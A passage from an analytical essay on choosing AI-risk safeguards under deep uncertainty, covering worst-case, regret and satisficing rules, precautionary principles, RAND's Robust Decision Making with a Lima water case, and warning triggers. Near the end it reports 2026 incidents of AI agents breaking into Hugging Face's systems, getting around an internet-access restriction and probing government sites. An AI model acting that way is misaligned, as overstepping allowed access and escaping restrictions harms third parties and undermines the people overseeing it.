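The worst-case rule doesn't have this problem, but it considers only one end of the range. Suppose a measure costs 12.9 and removes 80% of the risk, so that its expected loss is 12.9 + 20p. It is better than strict safeguards only if the probability is above 24.5%. The worst-case rule still leads to choosing it, because at 25%, the top of the range, its expected loss is 17.9 instead of 18. If the true probability is 0.1%, its expected loss is nearly five units higher than that of strict safeguards, while the most it could save anywhere in the range is 0.1.

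The Hurwicz rule uses both ends of the range but still leaves out the middle. Mogensen and Thorstad object that two policies can do about equally well in the extreme cases while one does much better in moderate ones, and neither rule takes that difference into account. They also think the Liberal rule gives individual probabilities too much power, because a single one can make a policy permissible even if it is terrible under all the others. These objections are part of the case for robust satisficing, which favours options that do well enough in many circumstances.

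Caution can be even more extreme under a rule based on states of the world that ignores their probabilities. Suppose humanity is either safe, or doomed whatever anyone does. A measure would slightly ease the last days in the doomed case, reducing the loss from 100 to 99.9, but would cause a loss of 50 in the safe case. Someone who considers only the worst state must adopt the measure. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that a set of axioms often used to justify this rule doesn't require that choice. If every possible result in some states is worse than every possible result in the others, the axioms also allow ignoring the bad states.

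This doesn't justify ignoring AI catastrophe in general, because most people in the debate think safeguards could affect whether it happens. A defender of the worst-case rule can also argue that permanent mistakes warrant some extra caution. But the official should first check whether 100 is a reasonable figure for the loss. Someone who thinks extinction would be worse than that should raise the figure. If they also use a pessimistic probability because the loss is permanent, they count its permanence twice.

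### Refusing free information

Someone who follows the worst-case rule can expect to do worse by learning free information, even if they can ignore it when making their choice, whereas someone with a single probability never expects this. Ellsberg's three-colour urn shows why the worst-case rule has this effect.

Before the draw, a person who follows the rule prefers betting on "black or yellow", which has a 2/3 chance of winning, to betting on "red or yellow", whose chance might be only 1/3. Now suppose they can find out whether the ball is yellow before they bet. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so they would switch to "red or yellow".

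So if they accept the information, they will end up with a bet that wins on red or yellow, and its chance of winning might be as low as 1/3. If they refuse it, they can keep the bet with a 2/3 chance. Someone who foresees this should refuse the information, and might even pay to avoid it. An official who follows the rule could reject a free study of AI risk for the same reason.

One reply is that people should choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it. The player could commit to the bet on "black or yellow" and then hear the information without harm. A legislature could similarly write into law which safeguards follow each result of a study. But the officials who later carry out the plan may conclude, by the same rule, that it has become the wrong choice.

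The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider offered another solution in 2003. The worst-case rule gives consistent choices if the set of probabilities is "rectangular", which means that it pairs every possible chance of receiving a piece of news with every possible probability after that news. For the urn, the person must combine every chance of yellow from 0 to 2/3 with every chance of red from 1/3 to 1 if the ball isn't yellow. "Black or yellow" might then have no chance of winning, so the person bets on "red or yellow" both before and after the news. But they achieve this consistency only by ignoring the fact that exactly a third of the balls are red. The solution also assumes that they know in advance what kind of news will come and in what order, which they probably won't for AI.

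The smooth ambiguity model can also produce inconsistent choices over time. The economist Larry Epstein raised separate objections to it in 2010, using thought experiments similar to Ellsberg's. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that the model handles those cases naturally, and in some ways better than the worst-case rule.

Permissive rules have a different problem. They can allow each step in a sequence that is foolish as a whole, as in Elga's example of someone who turns down two bets that together guarantee a profit. A government could adopt strict safeguards because they are best at a probability of 25%, spend the 8 units, and then abolish them before they take effect because doing nothing is best at 0.1%. To prevent this, an official who uses a permissive rule should also have to explain any later change of course by citing something they have learned.

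### Weak and strong precaution

Precautionary principles are the best-known attempt to put such rules into law. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Scientists and activists issued a stronger version, the Wingspread Statement, in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens harm, even if the causes aren't fully established, and puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry out the activity.

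Hardly anyone objects to the weak version, which rules out the argument that governments should do nothing about AI until someone proves it is dangerous. But it doesn't help the official choose between moderate and strict safeguards, because they can't tell which is cost-effective without some view of the probability.

A strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid companies from building advanced AI until they could show that it was safe. This rule gives a definite answer, but the answer is the same whether the risk is 0.1% or 25%, and however much society would lose by waiting. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions are paralysing, because precautions also create risks and so the principle forbids them too.

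This charge is serious for AI because excessive caution could itself be catastrophic. A long delay might leave people without technology that could have stopped a pandemic, or leave the least careful developers with the most advanced systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI would probably increase existential risk.

In the three-option example, strict safeguards lose 18 in the worst case, compared with 21 for moderate ones. But if strict safeguards could also add more than three percentage points to the chance of another catastrophe of the same size, and moderate ones couldn't, an official who follows the worst-case rule should choose moderate safeguards instead. The rule has to cover the dangers that safeguards create as well as the dangers of AI.

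The philosopher Daniel Steel partly answers the charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. He argues that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also condemn it. If a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a ban, for example, then a 0.1% chance that the ban causes a catastrophe is enough to rule it out. A government can demand stronger evidence before it acts, but it must apply the same standard to both dangers. This requirement removes many contradictions, but it may leave no version of the principle that recommends anything.

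Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, defends the worst-case rule only when people have no good basis for probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have unacceptable outcomes. AI fits the first condition fairly well. The second is doubtful for anyone who hopes that AI will cure diseases. The conditions are also hard to meet because no available option guarantees an acceptable minimum, since even strict safeguards leave 40% of the original risk.

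### When nobody knows whether a measure helps

The rules so far were easier to apply because the official knew that safeguards would reduce the risk. Sometimes that is uncertain. Audits, for example, might give companies false confidence. An official who can't defend any probabilities for a measure's good and bad effects can't calculate its average effect, and may be clueless about whether it does more good than harm.

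The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness. In simple cases, an act has unpredictable effects, and we have no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. Helping someone across the road might delay a driver and change who is born centuries later, but not helping might also change who is born. It seems reasonable to let these possibilities cancel out. In complex cases, we have real arguments on each side and no clear way to weigh them. Most AI policies are complex cases. For example, people can explain in detail how an audit might prevent a disaster and how it might contribute to one.

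Suppose a measure costs 1 and could do anything from cutting the risk by 20% to raising it by 10%. At a probability of 25%, the expected loss is between 21 and 28.5 with the measure, and 25 without it. The worst-case rule favours doing nothing. Minimax regret favours the measure, because adopting it could add up to 3.5 to the expected loss, while rejecting it could add up to 4. The Liberal and Maximal rules allow either choice. The worst-case rule led to the most safeguards in the earlier example but leads to the fewest here, so it doesn't always favour regulation.

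Andreas Mogensen, who wrote *Tough enough?* with Thorstad, has argued that this problem spreads to many attempts to do good. If an action's long-term effects matter far more than its immediate ones, and people can't tell whether those long-term effects are good or bad, the Maximal rule permits choices that most people trying to do good would reject. For example, a donor could choose a charity that does much less measurable good than another, because some defensible probabilities favour one charity and others favour the other. Mogensen thinks that no convincing decision theory yet accounts for the depth of this uncertainty and also supports the usual rankings, but he doesn't conclude that all choices are equally good.

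One response is to set aside the effects that nobody can predict and base the decision on the rest. This is sensible in Greaves's simple cases, but in the complex ones it ignores arguments that people have good reason to take seriously. Another response is to prefer measures that are easy to reverse, although a government that keeps reversing its policies may lose the chance to act in time.

Learning more about the probability of catastrophe won't remove this kind of cluelessness. An official who knew the risk was exactly 25% would still not know whether to adopt the measure. They would do better to study the measure's effects, for example by requiring audits at some companies and not others, and comparing how many dangerous faults each group finds before release and how quickly it releases new systems.

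## Testing policies across many scenarios

A decision rule can only rank options someone has already thought of. Under deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree on the right model, probabilities or values, analysts can also use scenarios to improve the options. They run each option through hundreds of possible futures, find where it fails, and redesign it.

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a popular version of this approach around 2000, called Robust Decision Making. It works like this:

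1. **Set out the problem.** The analysts and the people who have to decide list the options, the uncertainties outside their control and the measures of success. They also need a model of the relations between these, usually a computer simulation.
2. **Run every option through many futures.** Each future is one combination of values for the uncertain quantities. Nobody has to say how likely it is.
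3. **Find where each option fails.** A search program looks for the few conditions that best separate the failures from the successes.
4. **Revise the options.** The team adds or changes options to deal with the failures, then looks for new futures in which the revised options fail.
5. **Compare what is left.** The team shows the decision-makers the main trade-offs and repeats the process until further rounds add little.

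Analysts can introduce probabilities after testing the policies. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study in which Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate. Robalino and Lempert then mapped which probabilities would favour which policy. The combination was better than a tax alone if serious climate damage and certain departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely. Such a map extends the idea of a break-even probability from one uncertain quantity to two.

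### Lima's water plan

Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, tested a water plan for Lima, Peru. The city's water utility, SEDAPAL, proposed to build 12 projects, including reservoirs, tunnels and desalination plants, by 2040 for $2.3 billion. It was considering two more for $400 million. Its goal was to meet 90% of demand 90% of the time, measured monthly.

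Nobody knew how fast Lima would grow or how climate change would affect its rivers. The team let yearly demand range from 730 million to 1,790 million cubic metres, compared with about 855 million at the time, and let river flows fall by up to 60% or rise by up to 90%. They used a computer to draw 300 combinations spread across these ranges, then simulated the water system to see whether SEDAPAL would meet its goal in each.

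| What SEDAPAL builds | Cost | When it meets its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Never if demand is above about 920 million cubic metres |
| Six projects | $1.24 billion | If demand is near SEDAPAL's forecast of 1,125 million and rivers flow as in the past |
| Ten projects | $1.83 billion | Also in a few futures with higher demand or lower flows |
| Twelve projects | About $2.5 billion | In no additional futures |

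SEDAPAL could therefore postpone the last two projects and save over $600 million. The team also left out a reservoir and treatment plant costing $22 million, because they would have reduced the city's supply in dry futures. In the driest futures, and those with the highest demand, no combination of projects was enough, so SEDAPAL would also have to reduce demand.

Three of the projects faced legal or environmental obstacles. Without them, SEDAPAL could meet its goal only if demand was below its forecast, and building more than six of the remaining projects helped in just one of 300 futures. But three other projects, which together cost about $790 million, were in the best six-project plan whether or not the difficult ones went ahead. Kalra and colleagues recommended starting with projects that belong in every good plan and delaying the rest until SEDAPAL could tell which ones it needed from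 demand, river flows or news about the difficult projects.

The finding about the last two projects depends on the simulation and the ranges, but not on how likely any of the futures is, because those projects didn't make the difference between success and failure in any of them. 2040 is still years away, so nobody knows yet whether the cheaper plan will be enough.

### Robust satisficing and the three safeguards

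Robust satisficing means choosing the option that does well enough in the widest range of circumstances. In the earlier example, where p is the probability of catastrophe, the official chooses between doing nothing (an expected loss of 100p), moderate safeguards (1 + 80p) and strict ones (8 + 40p). To use robust satisficing, the official first has to decide the highest expected loss they would tolerate. The table shows how high p can rise before each option exceeds that limit, assuming p is at most 25%.

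| Highest tolerable loss | Nothing | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 3.75% | Always exceeds it |
| 12 | 12% | 13.75% | 10% |
| 16 | 16% | 18.75% | 20% |
| 22 | 22% | 25% | 25% |

Moderate safeguards pass over the widest range when the limit is 12, and strict safeguards do when it is 16. The ranking changes at limits of 5 and 15, so two officials who agree about everything else can choose differently because one tolerates slightly more loss. At limits of 21 or above, moderate and strict safeguards both pass over the whole range, so the official needs another reason to choose between them.

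In this example, setting a limit amounts to choosing a probability. The option that meets the limit over the widest range of p always has the lowest expected loss at the top of that range. An official with a limit of 12 therefore acts as if p were 13.75%, and one with a limit of 16 acts as if it were 20%. The limit may still be easier to discuss in public, because it concerns how much harm a society will accept rather than how likely a catastrophe is.

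A related method, info-gap decision theory, measures how wrong a best guess could be before an option stops being good enough. With Carlsmith's 5.1% as the best guess and a limit of 12, moderate safeguards are acceptable even if the true figure is 2.7 times as high.

Both methods check whether an option passes, but not by how much. The moratorium from the earlier example has an expected loss of 11 + 4p, so with a limit of 12 it passes at every probability up to 25%. Robust satisficing therefore selects it over the other three options. But at a probability of 0.1%, its expected loss is about 11, compared with 0.1 for doing nothing. At 25%, the other three options all fail, so the rule treats them as equally bad, although the expected loss under strict safeguards is 7 lower than under doing nothing.

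### Hidden probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing relies on the kind of probabilities it is supposed to avoid. To say that an option does well in "more" circumstances, someone has to measure how much of the range those circumstances cover, and that measure looks a lot like a probability. For example, if every percentage point between 0.1% and 25% counts equally, the average is 12.55%, and the official could use that as the estimate.

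How the probability range is measured can change which option is selected. Martin Starr's domain criterion, which helped to inspire robust satisficing, selects the option that is best over the largest part of the range. If percentage points count equally, moderate safeguards are best over 50% of the range, strict ones over 30% and doing nothing over 20%. But if the official counts ratios equally, so that the stretch from 0.1% to 1% matters as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%, doing nothing is best over 71% of the range. Robust satisficing avoids this problem in the three-option example, because an option that passes at one probability also passes at every lower one. The problem returns once several quantities are uncertain.

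Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer. If the evidence is too vague to support any single probability, then no probability in the set is correct, and the weights can't be the chances of each being correct. They aren't sure that this will persuade people. Researchers in the field often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The answer also doesn't work when the set contains futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen. Anyone who chose one plan for Lima over another because it succeeded in 200 of the 300 futures rather than 180 would be treating those futures as about equally likely. That is a good reason to trust results that hold in every future more than results that depend on counting futures.

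### Why "good enough" might be better than best

They also ask why anyone should look for options that are good enough in many circumstances instead of options that are best in many. They answer by treating each probability in the set as a voter. Under Starr's criterion, each voter supports only its favourite option, while under robust satisficing it supports every option it finds acceptable, as in approval voting.

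Voting only for favourites can split the vote between similar policies. Suppose the official replaces moderate safeguards with two nearly identical versions, one slightly cheaper and the other slightly more effective. Each is best over half of the range where moderate safeguards were best, so each gets about 25% of the vote. Strict safeguards now win with 30%, although nothing important has changed. Approval voting avoids this because a voter can support both versions.

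This works only if the limit is fixed. Lempert and his colleagues usually define "good enough" as having low regret, partly because decision-makers don't want to look foolish in hindsight. But adding an option can then change how the others rank, as the moratorium did under minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute limit. They add that a disaster that makes the Earth uninhabitable is still a catastrophe if nobody could have prevented it, even though every option would then have zero regret.

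Mogensen and Thorstad admit that approval voting may not be the best system either. They think the strongest obstacle to justifying the rule is that some systems let voters rank all the options and need no limit.

### A defence of the method as a rule of thumb

Thorstad's *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives another defense of Robust Decision Making and similar methods, treating them as heuristics, or practical procedures that ignore some information to reach good decisions with reasonable effort. Even if the right choice is the one with the highest expected value, calculating expected values directly may be a poor way to find it, just as someone who calculated the value of every kindness to their family might treat them worse.

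He argues that a full probability model of a deeply uncertain problem can be too expensive for most institutions, and that many consultants would refuse to build one because they couldn't make it reliable. A more complex model can also predict worse than a simple one if there is too little data to fit it. Institutions can use methods that test policies across many scenarios to make the final choice, and also to work out how to involve experts, look for new options and decide when to stop analysing. He makes the same point in reply to critics who say these methods only repackage old decision rules.

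But a heuristic needs evidence that it works, and on this point Thorstad's defence conflicts with his earlier paper with Mogensen. They wrote that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of policies chosen this way, and that existing studies of the methods are about how people use and perceive them. Lempert and his colleagues have also said that the claim that these methods improve decisions needs testing. The defence is therefore most convincing for problems like Lima's, where engineers understand the system well even though they can't predict demand or rainfall.

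### What RAND and others have done for AI

RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, applies the same general outlook to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It recommends preparing for a range of futures instead of planning around one forecast, using flexible strategies that can adapt to surprises and withstand shocks. It reviews forecasting methods and advises policymakers, but does not test policies. Large language models wrote most of the draft under the direction of RAND's researchers, who checked and revised it.

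Also at RAND, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that national security leaders should plan for AI crises before they know how the technology will develop. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on exercises in which participants discussed how the US government should respond to an AGI scenario. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises are useful evidence of how a belief about AI can drive policy, but discussing one scenario can't show which policy would do well across hundreds.

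*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled military threats, whatever course AI takes. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, and it aims neither to win a race to AGI nor to slow it down. Outside RAND, Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues for using scenarios in AI governance and reviews methods for doing so, a step that comes before testing any policy.

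To apply Kalra and colleagues' approach to water to AI risk, analysts would need a model that calculates how each safeguard changes the outcome. They could start with a narrower problem, such as SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios, which already have formulas for expected damage. They could add safeguards as options, vary the inputs over wide ranges and look for the combinations in which each safeguard fails. For the loss of human control, the equations would be guesses too, so analysts should also test every option in several models with different structures.

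### Measures that help at any level of risk

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting where members of Congress and outside experts discussed "no-regrets" actions against AI risks, meaning actions worth taking however AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor favour one such approach, resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, for example by securing computer networks.

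Suppose such a measure costs 1 but saves 1.5 by preventing ordinary cyberattacks, and also removes 5% of the risk of catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected loss is −0.5 + 95p with the measure and 100p without it. The measure is better at every value of p, so the sceptics and the worried group from the 2023 study should both support it.

But an official who took only this measure would still face an expected loss of 23.25 at a probability of 25%, compared with 18 under strict safeguards, so a measure that helps at every level of risk may not help enough when the risk is high. The official could combine it with moderate safeguards, for an expected loss of 0.5 + 76p if their effects on the risk multiply. The combination would keep the expected loss within a limit of 12 up to a probability of about 15%, compared with 13.75% for moderate safeguards alone.

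By definition, nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so resilience can help only by stopping a smaller disaster from growing into one, as at Carlsmith's fifth step. Few measures are completely free of regret. The RAND review points out that money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones, and that badly designed rules can favour large companies or discourage research whose loss nobody will notice.

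### Acting on a trigger

Officials can also adopt moderate safeguards now and promise to switch to strict ones if they see a particular warning sign. Suppose the warning sign appears 80% of the time if the risk is 25% and 10% of the time if the risk is 0.1%, and that it appears early enough for the strict safeguards to work fully.

| Plan | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 25% | Largest regret at these two probabilities |
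|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate throughout | 1.08 | 21 | 3 |
| Strict throughout | 8.04 | 18 | 7.94 |
| Moderate, then strict after a warning | 1.78 | 18.6 | 1.68 |

The plan with a trigger has a smaller maximum regret than either fixed plan, but it depends on a good signal. A false alarm adds 6.96 to the expected loss, while a correct alarm saves only 3. If the official thinks the two levels of risk are equally likely, the warning is worth acting on only if it is at least 2.3 times as likely to occur in the dangerous case as in the other. If the dangerous case has only a 10% chance, the warning has to be about 21 times as likely there. False alarms can also make people ignore the next warning, which this calculation leaves out.

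Lead time matters as much as accuracy. If strict safeguards start so late that they remove less than 48% of the risk instead of 60%, switching to them isn't worthwhile even when the risk really is 25%. Waiting for clearer evidence reduces false alarms but leaves less time to act. A government can ease this trade-off by preparing early, for instance by drafting a licensing law and training inspectors.

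The RAND review suggests two signals for AI: systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Both are specific enough to observe and could appear before a catastrophe. In RAND's examples, though, the response is to revise assumptions about how soon AGI might arrive. A working trigger also needs a responsible party, a required action, a deadline, and a condition for stopping.

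Signals can also go out of date. The review notes that leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years because AI systems reach the top scores, and that test questions leak into training data. It recommends combining several imperfect indicators and updating them far more often than once a year. AI companies can best measure how much of their research AI does, but competition and fear of regulation give them reasons not to share the result, so a company may control the evidence that it should stop.

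### Thresholds and pauses in practice

AI companies' safety policies contain triggers, called capability thresholds, that call for stronger safeguards once an AI system can do certain dangerous things. Some of these rules have already changed under pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

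The break-even formula shows why a company might want such an exception. Suppose a pause costs 8 and a catastrophe would cost 100. If a pause by every company removes 60% of the risk, it is worthwhile at any probability of catastrophe above 13.3%. If a pause by one company alone removes only 5%, the break-even probability is 160%, so no estimate of the risk could justify it. But the exception makes the rule weakest when companies are racing closely, which may be when a pause matters most. A trigger that binds every company would avoid this problem.

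OpenAI twice paused some of its work in 2026, though no law required it to. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, it paused much of the work on its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around a restriction on internet access, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer.

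These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes make a real sacrifice for safety. But they came after systems had escaped their limits, too late to prevent those incidents. OpenAI said it would resume the work it stopped in September once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders can't check that confidence as they could check a published test result.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, and two days later it began releasing the model. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities. Crossing the threshold therefore led OpenAI to restrict access but not to stop the release. That may have been reasonable, but anyone who had relied on the threshold to halt a release would have been wrong.

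Analysts can test triggers before relying on them. The World Bank's *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019) examined the triggers in SEDAPAL's drought plan and measured how the plan would perform in possible future droughts. For AI, an analyst could apply a proposed trigger to the records of 2026 and check whether it would have gone off before the July attack, how much warning it would have given, and how many times it would have stopped work that turned out to be harmless.
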